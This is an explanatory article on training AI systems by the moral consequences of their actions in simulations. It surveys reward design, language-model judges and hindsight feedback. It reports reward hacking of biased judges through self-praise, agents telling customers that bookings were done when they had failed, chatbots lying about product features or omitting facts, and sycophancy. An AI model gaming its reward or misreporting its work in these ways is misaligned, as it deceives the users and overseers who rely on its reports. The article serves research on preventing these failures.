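# Training AI systems on the moral consequences of their conduct in simulated environments

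## What does it mean to score an AI system's conduct by its consequences?

Training on moral consequences is a proposed way of making AI systems behave well. Developers let a system act in a simulated setting and compute its training score from what happens there, including who was harmed, which promises the system kept, and which rules it respected. In the more common method, a person or another AI model reads what the system wrote and rates how ethical it seems, and training makes highly rated text more likely. Proponents of training on consequences worry that a system trained on such ratings can learn to sound good without acting well.

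For example, an AI agent running a parts supplier has promised a clinic a part by Friday and has only one in stock. When a second buyer offers more money, the agent writes the clinic a considerate apology and ships the part to the second buyer. Whether training encourages or discourages this depends on what the score is based on.

### How a reward changes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) describe it as a loop in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*. At each step, the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns the next state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In a language model, the weights (billions of adjustable numbers) make up that rule.

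The environment is a program that receives the agent's actions, changes its own state and returns observations. For the supplier, it would contain the stock, the bank balance, the inbox, the calendar and the clinic. An episode is one run from start to finish, say from Monday morning to the following Monday. During the episode, the environment records states and actions in an event log, which is separate from anything the agent writes about itself. The agent might write in its weekly report that every customer is satisfied, while the log shows a shipment to the second buyer and no delivery to the clinic.

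Training then works by adjusting the weights after each batch of episodes. A basic version of the update is:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, G for the total reward of the episode and b for the average reward over many episodes. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient in front of it is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The step size η sets how far to move them. An episode's actions become more likely if it earned more than the average reward and less likely if it earned less.

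Suppose a toy policy with one adjustable weight ships to the clinic in 20% of episodes. It gets a reward of 1 for shipping there and 0 for selling to the other buyer, and it receives no information about promises. With a step size of 1, one update averaged over many episodes raises the 20% to about 23%, and twenty such updates raise it to about 90%.

This procedure has limits that matter for moral training. The reward is a number with no explanation, so a high score at the end of an episode makes everything the agent did in it somewhat more likely, including the phrasing of its emails as well as its shipping decisions. Only comparing many episodes can separate the actions that led to the reward from those that merely accompanied it. An agent that never tries shipping to the clinic cannot learn to do so from reward alone. Consequences that would come after the episode ends don't count at all.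 Many set-ups also discount later rewards. At a rate of 0.9 per step, a harm that arrives twenty steps later weighs about an eighth as much as the same harm now. Whoever chooses the discount rate and the last day of the episode is therefore making a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

### Why moral reward usually goes to text

The most familiar way to get a reward for a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's outputs and developers use the rankings as the training signal. Tennant and colleagues explain that this method is attractive because raters can recognise qualities that nobody knows how to define. Developers used it to reduce the toxicity of model outputs without first writing down what toxicity means in every possible sentence. Constitutional AI, a later method, has a language model do the rating, following written principles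 drawn from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and companies' terms of service. One principle asks it to choose the response "that's more ethical and moral". In both methods a judge, human or machine, reads text and scores it, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Scoring text suited chatbots that answer one question at a time, because they produce little else, but it suits agents less well because they also place orders and move money.

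In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to training AI systems on "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. For example, a health assistant could be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels instead of an expert's assessment of its advice. People can still provide grounded rewards if they judge the results, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good after eating it rather than by grading its recipe.

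Silver and Sutton are concerned with capability rather than morals. A rater cannot reward a strategy whose merits the rater fails to see, so ratings limit what the agent can discover. The moral proposal also argues against relying on ratings, but because an agent can charm its rater. It also moves the training into simulation, whereas Silver and Sutton look mainly to signals from the real world. Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of experience even in simple environments, as Tennant and colleagues note, and an agent gathers that experience partly by doing the wrong thing and scoring badly, so few people would let one train in a working clinic.

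Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built 25 text adventure games for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) and annotated every possible game state for its moral content. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that one can judge whether a system is likely to act on a moral value only by giving it morally loaded decisions to make. It describes worlds where an agent moves around a grid as too simple for most ethical questions, and recommends text games as a starting point.

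### Rewarding words, acts and effects

A reward can depend on what the agent says or reasons, on the action it takes, or on what follows from the action. The standard mathematical form of a reward covers the last two. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe the reward as a function of the current state, the action and the resulting state. A designer can score acts using the current state and the action, or score effects using the resulting state. Scoring what the agent says or reasons requires a separate judgment of how the text reads.

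Recent experiments keep these apart in their formulas. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares two rewards for language models that play a simple game of cooperation:

$$R_{\text{env}} + \alpha R_{\text{action}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{env}} + \beta R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

Both formulas include the agent's own payoff in the game. One adds a moral score for the agent's move. The other adds a score from 0 to 4 that a language model gives to the agent's moral reasoning, based partly on its quality and partly on whether it supports the move. The study set both α and β at 0.5, and nobody had checked the language model's scores against human moral judgments. *MoralReason* (2025) adds together a reward for choosing the action that fits a given moral theory and a reward for using that theory's keywords. An action score can also come from an authority outside the environment.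 The "moral judge" in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) checks an action in a given state and sends a correction if the action violated an obligation.

The difference between scoring acts and scoring effects appears even in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Tennant and colleagues use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. One of their moral rewards is utilitarian and adds up both players' payoffs. Another is deontological, meaning that it enforces a duty, in this case by penalizing an agent for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. Suppose the other player did cooperate in the previous round. The payoffs sum to 5 whether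 the agent now defects while the other player cooperates or the reverse, so the utilitarian reward is the same in both cases. The deontological reward penalizes the agent only in the first case.

In the supplier example, a judge using a rubric that rewards honesty, empathy and an admission of fault will give the apology high marks. If the rubric also covers the agent's reasoning, the agent can argue that the extra money keeps the firm in business so it can serve many clinics. Training on those marks makes the sale more likely, along with the reasoning and the apology.

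A reward for the act depends on whether shipping to the second buyer was permissible in that state. If the description of the state omits the promise, the sale will be judged as an ordinary sale at a good price rather than as a breach.

A reward for effects is based on what the simulation records after the apology. The later entries show that Friday passed without the clinic having its part, a machine stood idle, and patients went home untreated. Turning such entries into numbers is a separate problem. The apology affects the score only through what it changes. If its warning reaches the clinic early enough for the clinic to borrow a part elsewhere, fewer patients lose their appointments and the score goes up. A graceful apology and a curt one earn the same score if they are sent in the same hour and the clinic responds in the same way.

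Scoring by consequences also has a drawback, since it ignores the agent's reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik note that philosophers distinguish doing the right thing from responding fittingly, which requires doing it for the right reason. Someone who gives to a medical charity to look good has not responded fittingly. An agent that ships to the clinic only because the second buyer's payment bounced serves the clinic just as well as one that meant to keep its word. Scoring the agent's reasoning is an attempt to capture that difference, but it covers only the reasons the agent writes down.

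### Promises and rules are not consequences

So far "consequences" has covered harm, promises and rules, but philosophers use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism about acts as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, not on the nature of the act or anything that happened before it. On this view, a past promise can matter only indirectly, because breaking it may upset people or spoil their plans. Liberman explains in *Consequentialism and Promises* (2020) that, on the simplest consequentialist accounts, people must keep their promises only to the extent that meeting the expectations those promises raised leads to better results.

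In a variant of the story, the clinic has a spare part, so no patient suffers, and the second buyer is delighted. Judged by its effects on people, the sale now looks harmless and perhaps good, but it still breaks a promise. To detect that, a program has to search the log for the commitment and check to whom the agent made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on promises explains why they are especially awkward for consequentialists: the promiser owes the duty only to the person who received the promise, not equally to everyone. If the supplier has a rule against selling reserved stock, the agent also breaks that rule at the moment of sale, whatever happens on Friday.

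The proposal therefore combines two kinds of scoring, which Tennant and colleagues call consequentialist and norm-based. The reason for combining them is practical, since a program can find both a harm and a breach of a norm in the event log. An outcome reward is a training score that a program computes from that log, and it covers both acts in their context and their effects.

Philosophically, this may well be only a disagreement about the word "consequence", but an engineer checking for a broken promise needs the entries from before the sale either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry counts the action itself among its "overall consequences", and some philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form. A consequentialist who thinks false belief is bad in itself can also say that breaking a promise does damage, because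 the promiser created a belief and then made it false.

If a designer subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for each broken promise, the agent will break a promise when it gains enough elsewhere in the score, and it will break one promise to keep two others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral theory with this structure, a "utilitarianism of rights" that minimises total violations and so permits some in order to prevent more. People who think a promise binds the person who made it will find this too permissive.

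But sometimes it is right to break a promise. Knoks and Slavkovik use the stock example of someone who can either meet a friend for dinner, as promised, or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why the friend is owed an apology. If the second buyer were an emergency ward with a patient on the table, the supplier's apology would be appropriate. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that a standard reward can represent this, because it rates actions as good or bad in only one respect, while reasons differ in kind and do not always add up like numbers. Their objection applies as much to a judge's ratings as to outcome rewards, but an outcome reward is the total of separate entries, so a person can check which of them lowered it.

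No part of the procedure tests whether the designer chose the right weights. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with "Cake or Death", a deliberately absurd problem from an early paper by Abel and colleagues. The agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. The reward is 1 for baking in one possible state and 3 for killing in the other. They observe that if this reward function is the moral standard, killing is the right act in the second state.

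### Two claims to test

The argument for training on outcomes depends on a claim about faking and a claim about transfer, which occurs when trained behaviour persists in situations that differ from the training environment.

Outcomes are supposed to be harder to fake than language, which seems plausible. An agent can write a considerate apology without giving anything up, but to get a delivery to the clinic into the log, it has to ship the part, unless it finds a flaw in the program that keeps the log. Such flaws are a familiar problem. Tennant and colleagues list reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, among the standing risks of reinforcement learning.

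The claim about transfer is that conduct learned this way will hold outside the simulation, when the clinic is real. Even sympathetic sources are cautious about this. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents, which mastered board games and video games in simulators, never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Tennant and colleagues warn that if the simulated environment misrepresents the real setting, a policy learned there may not behave well in the world. For example, the supplier's agent might learn to keep its promises or to keep only those tracked in a log, and both policies would earn the same reward in training.

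## Why can ratings of text reward the wrong conduct, and does showing raters the outcome help?

The claim that outcomes are harder to fake than language depends partly on how easy language is to fake. Several studies from 2026 bear on this by examining language models as judges and what happens when another model gets its reward or instructions from the judge's scores.

### How training finds a judge's weak spots

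Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is what the judge adds for features it favours, such as length or flattery, and ε is random error. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of B during training while the average of r_true stays level or falls.

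Random errors in a judge's scores do little lasting harm, because they raise an answer's score about as often as they lower it and mostly cancel over thousands of episodes. A bias doesn't cancel, because it always pushes scores the same way. Suppose the average score is 0.6 and the judge adds 0.5 to any answer that praises itself. A self-praising answer of average quality then scores 1.1, which is 0.5 above the average, while a better answer without self-praise might score 0.7, only 0.1 above it. The training update is based on these differences, so it pushes five times as hard towards self-praise as towards the better answer. An answer that lost 0.2 in quality to make room for self-praise would still gain 0.3 overall. Adding a sentence of self-praise is also much easier than writing a better answer.

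In ordinary training nobody can observe true quality directly or tell one bias from another, so Wang and colleagues added known biases to the reward. One judge, the language model Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against the task's rubric. A second judge, using the same model, checked only for one chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The four features were certain words, warm closing phrases, a rigid three-part layout and self-praise. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined reward. For each feature, they did one run on instruction-following tasks and one on health questions, making eight runs in total.

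In six of the eight runs, the combined reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table shows when the hacking began and how the model then scored on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task. For comparison, training with no planted bias raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3 on the instruction-following benchmark and from 42.8 to 47.4 on the health benchmark.

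| Task | Planted bias | Step at which hacking set in | Odds ratio in early training | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

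On both tasks, the model that learned to praise itself ended up well below where it started. The other two health runs finished slightly above the untrained model, so in those runs the hacking removed most of the benefit of training.

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that good answers have the feature more often than poor ones. Generally, the higher the ratio, the sooner the hacking began. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. If good medical answers already tend to end warmly, training also makes warm endings more common, and the model soon produces enough of them for the bonus to take effect. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers and took more than 450 steps to spread, so a developer who stopped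 at step 400 would probably have missed the problem.

Two runs showed no hacking, the one with warm closings on instruction tasks and the one with the three-part layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them. If so, the judge was still biased, and the model might have exploited that bias in a longer run.

Checking with another judge may not help. The self-praising model from the instruction tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a language-model judge, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's judge may also favor self-praising answers. They also tested automatic monitors on the six hacked runs. Monitors that examined samples from one training step at a time raised no alarm in three of them. An agent that compared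 early answers with late ones and ran its own statistics caught all six, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average.

These experiments show how a judge's bias affects training, but not how large real judges' biases are, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus. When they repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the model still took longer to adopt the features that were less correlated with good answers. The "clean" rubric score only approximates true quality, because it also came from a language model that may have its own biases.

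Optimisers can also find biases in real judges that nobody planted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The weights stay fixed, but the selection is similar to that in training. In one case, the task was to find contract clauses that broke a policy and explain the problem. The judge that compared these explanations with a human reviewer's relied heavily on certain stock terms. The rewriting process settled on instructions that added a preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses.

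Wahi's paper is a field report with single-run figures and test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so how the gain came about matters more than the exact percentages. Some of its other examples concern how a judge ranks harms. One agent flagged an illegal three-year contract term that renewed automatically, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. Another judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. A judge like that has detected the relevant fact but given it the wrong weight, so telling it to read more carefully is unlikely to help.

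Rewriting the rubric didn't help much either. A code-quality judge started out agreeing exactly with the reference scores 46.3% of the time, and four rounds of revising its criteria never got it above that. Agreement rose to 51.9% only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the criteria. (Most of the reference scores came from a model calibrated on human ratings, not from people.)

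### Credit for success that never happened

An agent's description of its own work can mislead a judge even if nobody has trained the agent to exploit the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders for simulated customers. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one to decide whether the agent succeeded. The judge doesn't see this comparison and has to decide from a transcript of the episode, which includes the agent's messages and the booking system's replies.

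With a general-purpose rubric, the judge passed 9 of the 52 episodes that had failed and only 2 of the 10 that had succeeded. Since 9 of the 11 episodes it passed were failures, most of the reward would have gone to failed work if its verdicts had been used as the reward in a training run.

In one episode, the booking system replied that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save from a set of downgrades but never made the changes. A third agent promised a certificate that was "immediately available" without having verified the order. The judge passed all three with high confidence, even though the transcript of the flight case showed the booking system's reply a few lines above the agent's message.

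Quinn and colleagues tried to fix this by grounding the rubric in outcomes. A language model reviewed cases the judge had got wrong, along with the actual outcomes, and rewrote the criteria to match. The new criteria included whether the agent had run into tool errors and whether it had fulfilled the request. On new episodes, the judge passed 6 of the 52 failures with the new rubric, compared with 9 with the original. That is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half, and the whole difference comes from the three episodes above. The improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Adding four labelled examples to the original rubric raised the number of false passes from 9 to 17. On a separate set of shopping tasks, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the general rubric and 22 with the new one.

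The same 7-billion-parameter model was both the judge and the agent in this study. A stronger judge would presumably miss fewer error messages, but a stronger agent might write more convincing accounts of what it had done, so it isn't clear that the problem shrinks when both improve.

Hardly any of these tasks are moral ones. They involve following instructions, answering health questions, reviewing contracts and changing flights, and they mostly test accuracy or competence. The argument applies to moral rubrics by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close, because the argument requires only a judge with a consistent preference and a model that is rewarded for satisfying it. A moral rubric may even be easier to exploit, because an agent can express empathy and remorse largely through wording, as in the supplier's apology to the clinic, without changing what it does. Judges that score an agent's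 moral reasoning face the same problem.

### Raters have to guess what happens next

Human raters would have a related problem even if they had no taste for flattery. They usually rate an answer before its effects have occurred, so the rating contains a prediction, which depends on what the rater believes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a rater comparing two routes that an agent might take, one of which is quicker but takes more skill to complete without disaster. A rater who thinks the agent is highly capable will prefer the quicker route. If the trained agent turns out to be less capable than that, training on the rater's preference can lead to a catastrophe. The paper also reports an experiment in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

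A model that learns from ratings can therefore raise its score by making the rater optimistic, without doing anything useful. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is a familiar form of this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". The example shows that sycophancy occurs in deployed systems, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

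As a remedy, Liang, Hu and colleagues (January 2025) proposed in *RLHS* that raters see the outcome of advice before they rate it. The method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates the outcome because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be costly and unethical.

Their argument rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing advice. The foresight value is the benefit that a person expects, given what they believe at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit the person goes on to get, added up over the steps that follow, with later steps counting for less. During training the real future is unknown, so the method uses an expected hindsight value, averaged over futures drawn from a simulator:

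$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

In these formulas, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation and s is the state of the world, such as which televisions have which features. EU(s, z) is the expected benefit if the world is in state s and the person acts on z. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. The foresight value draws s from the person's own beliefs, b, and the hindsight value draws it from the simulator's beliefs, P^W.

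In both formulas, the adviser's words can change z, which affects what the person does. In the foresight value, z also affects what the person believes about the world, so the adviser can raise the value just by making the world sound better than it is.

For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, so a purchase is worth 1 if the set has it and −1 if it doesn't. The listing for a cheap set omits the resolution, and in the simulator, the set has a 30% chance of being 8K. A chatbot tells the shopper that the set definitely has 8K, and the shopper, now 95% sure, buys it. The purchase's foresight value, based on the shopper's belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Its hindsight value, based on the simulator's probability, is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. An honest chatbot would instead recommend a more expensive set that certainly has 8K, worth, say, 0.8 on both measures. The lie therefore scores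 0.10 higher than the honest recommendation in foresight but 1.20 lower in hindsight.

The simulator may well be wrong about the television. Suppose it puts the chance of 8K at 60% when it should be 30%. The purchase then has a hindsight value of 0.20, which is too high, but nothing the chatbot says can raise it further, because the designer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the conversation were included, the simulator might treat the chatbot's claim as a fact about the television, and lying would be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the advantage holds even with an inaccurate simulator, including one that runs on the adviser's own model.

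This holds only for the incentive to distort predictions. If the simulator wrongly put the chance of 8K at 95%, the chatbot would earn a high reward whenever a shopper bought that set, and it could get shoppers to buy it by disparaging the alternatives. Hiding the conversation from the simulator stops the chatbot from causing such errors, but the chatbot can still learn to steer people towards choices that the simulator overrates.

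Liang and colleagues also work out how far into the future a rater needs to see. When a rater compares two advisers after seeing N further steps, the resulting error in the comparison is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1 - \gamma}$$

where γ is the discount per step and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 when N is 0, which is the case of ordinary feedback. It falls to about 2.2 after 20 steps and below 0.1 after 50. The result assumes a rater who picks the better option more reliably the further apart the options are. It also assumes that what the rater sees is what really happens.

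### Shopping advice with and without hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping chatbots, but also on restaurant recommendations and online course advice. In the shopping task, each product has a price and eight features, and its listing may leave some features unspecified. The shopper can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot, which has the listings. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper.

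The simulated shopper had a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talked to chatbots from two stores. After each conversation, it reasoned in writing about its options and then bought one of three products or nothing. The simulator then revealed whether the purchase met the requirement, and the shopper said which store had served it better. Training updated the chatbot's weights to make advice like the preferred store's more likely. The comparison chatbots went through the same process, except that the shopper chose between the stores before learning how the purchase had turned out. Each chatbot learned from 10,000 such comparisons.

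Because a model simulated the shopper, Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's. They showed each of ten scenarios to 30 participants, and the model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

The researchers used a separate score, called true utility, to measure how well the shopper really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the shopper pays $1,250 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

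Ordinary feedback produced chatbots that pleased shoppers but harmed them. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with proximal policy optimization, a method in which the model keeps producing new answers and a learned scoring model rates them. After training on immediate ratings, its average satisfaction score was 0.97 on a normalised scale, but its true utility was −0.71, so shoppers would have been much better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. This was a large improvement, but still only slightly better for shoppers than buying nothing.

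Direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons collected beforehand, had similar results. True utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight. The loss from immediate feedback was significantly smaller than with the other method, possibly because a model that keeps generating new answers during training has more chances to find what pleases the rater.

The researchers also tested the claim that the simulator needn't be very accurate. They replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicted outcomes less well. With proximal policy optimization, true utility dropped from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This supports the claim, at least for a simulator that only has to predict whether a product has a feature, but simulating a whole organisation or a town is much harder.

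In one conversation, the shopper wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, didn't list its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly named the two qualifying sets and then recommended the $1,010 one as the cheapest with 8K. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the set at $1,438.

The main human study had 200 participants and used two Llama-3-8B chatbots trained with direct preference optimization. Each participant shopped with one of the chatbots in one of ten scenarios, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

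| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost identically, with the one that was misleading them slightly higher. A shop that collected only these ratings would have no reason to change anything. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher early ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant connection between early ratings and purchases for the other chatbot.

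The comparison is fairly clean, because both chatbots began as the same model and differed mainly in when the simulated shopper gave its feedback. However, the setting was artificial. Participants chose from a short menu of questions, read replies generated in advance, and regretted products they had not actually paid for. The study took about five minutes and paid $1.10.

### Does the honesty carry over to other tasks?

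Liang and colleagues then gave the trained models standard tests unrelated to shopping. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, HaluEval checks whether it can spot made-up content, and TrustLLM covers a range of trust issues, including privacy. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they report that the hindsight-trained model consistently did better than the baselines on all three, while the harm from ordinary feedback persisted.

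The changes vary in size. On TrustLLM's questions about made-up content, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after ordinary feedback and 0.50 after hindsight. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, went from 0.685 to 0.700 with ordinary feedback and to 0.667 with hindsight, both small changes. When asked for private email addresses, the original model refused 62% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary feedback and 71% after hindsight. It isn't obvious why training on advice about televisions should affect these refusals. Perhaps the model became more cautious in general about stating things it shouldn't reveal or couldn't vouch for.

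On HaluEval's question-answering test, accuracy was 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training with ordinary feedback and 0.58 after training with hindsight feedback. On this test, hindsight helped almost entirely by avoiding the damage that ordinary feedback did. These results are encouraging, because training on one narrow task could easily have had no effect elsewhere or made the model worse. But they provide little evidence about conduct, because in these tests the model answers questions or classifies text and never manages stock, money or other people's appointments.

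### What a hindsight rating leaves out

RLHS changes what the rater knows, but the reward is still a rating. The rater reads the conversation as well as the result, so a charming manner or a good excuse can still raise the rating. The flight case from Quinn and colleagues is a warning, since the judge had the error message and still passed the agent. The human study suggests that people do mark the chatbot down after learning that their television lacks 8K, but that failure is unusually plain and leaves the chatbot no room to argue that things turned out well.

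Raters can also respond only to the outcomes they are shown. In most of the experiments, shoppers learned about the product they had bought but not the others. Liang and colleagues describe a case where this went wrong. A shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One model with them cost $950, another cost $770, and the listing for a third, at $584, didn't mention the racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 machine qualified. The shopper bought it and found that the racks did adjust, so had no reason to complain. If the $584 machine really lacked adjustable racks, the purchase had a true utility of $770 / $950, or about 0.81. Training had discouraged lies that the shopper would later discover, but it still left room for undetected omissions. The researchers also tried showing shoppers information about every product, which closes this gap in a shop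 with three products but would be hard to do in most real settings.

The person who gives the rating is also the only person whose interests count. That works for shopping advice, because whoever buys the wrong television has to live with it. In the supplier example, the second buyer pays more but gets a part that works, so they would, if anything, rate the sale higher a week later than at the time. The clinic would rate it very differently, but it has no say unless the designer thinks to ask it, and its patients are even less likely to be asked.

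*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), an early proof of concept, tries to include people outside the conversation by having a language model project what might happen across society as a result of a piece of advice. For advice on economic policy, the projection might cover employment or public opinion. The method then uses the projected consequences to revise the advice or retrain the model that gave it. The simulator's task is much harder here, because it has to predict the behaviour of a whole society instead of the features of one television.

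RLHS also simulates outcomes only as far as a single purchase, although its own theory suggests that feedback is more accurate when raters see further ahead. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. For example, a supplier that breaks a promise may lose the clinic's trust months later, after many other orders, and a simulation that ends on delivery day would miss that. The chatbots were also small even for their time, at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might learn faster from hindsight or get better at the omissions that hindsight fails to catch, and we can't tell which from experiments on models this small.

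The true utility score avoids several of these problems. A program can compute it from the listings, the shopper's requirement and the price paid, without anyone's opinion of the chatbot's manner. The dishwasher advice scores lower because of the omission, even though the shopper never noticed it. These experiments used the score to check the chatbots after training, but the training rewards came from the simulated shoppers' ratings.

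## How can harm, broken promises and broken rules be computed from what happened?

In the shopping experiments, a program could calculate how well a customer had done from a price list and a single requirement. What a supplier does in a week affects more people in more ways. Before a program can score that week, someone has to decide whose welfare counts, which log entries to measure it by, how long to keep counting effects and what to compare the result with.

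### Whose welfare, and for how long?

The supplier's decisions could affect the clinic, its patients, the second buyer, and the firm's owner and staff. Leaving someone out gives their welfare a weight of zero. The designer also has to choose whose view of a person's welfare to use. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) usually uses the affected person's own view but allows exceptions. For example, when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's view of what is good for the child may be the better measure.

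Welfare doesn't appear in a log, so the program needs variables that stand for it. In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drones to choose routes across small grids. To represent welfare, they used the time needed to reach the patient for a drone carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, and changes in the animal populations for a drone crossing a game reserve. In the supplier's case, missed appointments could stand for the harm to the clinic. If the log shows eight missed appointments and the designer judges that each should count for 50 points, the loss is 400. The designer could easily count the same loss twice, by subtracting points for the idle machine and again for the appointments it couldn't serve.

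Some consequences come after an episode ends. An episode that ends on Thursday, for example, leaves out appointments missed on Friday. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) deals with a small version of this problem, in which an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Its method continues the simulation with the agent doing nothing and counts what happens at every later step, because checking only one later step would miss anything after it. For the supplier's week, a designer could likewise run the simulator until every deadline from that week has passed.

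### Harm as a shortfall from a baseline

A patient who goes untreated on Friday might have gone untreated anyway. To count as harm, the result has to be worse than something, and that something is the baseline:

$$H(s) = \sum_i w_i \max\bigl(0,\; u_i(b) - u_i(s)\bigr)$$

Here u_i(s) is person i's welfare in the actual state s, u_i(b) is their welfare in the baseline state b, and w_i is the weight the designer gives them. Taking the maximum with zero ensures that only losses count. Because the program does this for each person separately, one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

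*Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses a formula of this kind, with the result of a default action as the baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar comparison to estimate how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause. *Counterfactual harm* also defines benefit in the same way as harm but with the comparison reversed, and proves that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between an action and the default.

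This result helps explain when the baseline matters. A fixed baseline can change which option scores best if only losses count, but not if gains and losses count equally, because it then subtracts the same amount from every option's score.

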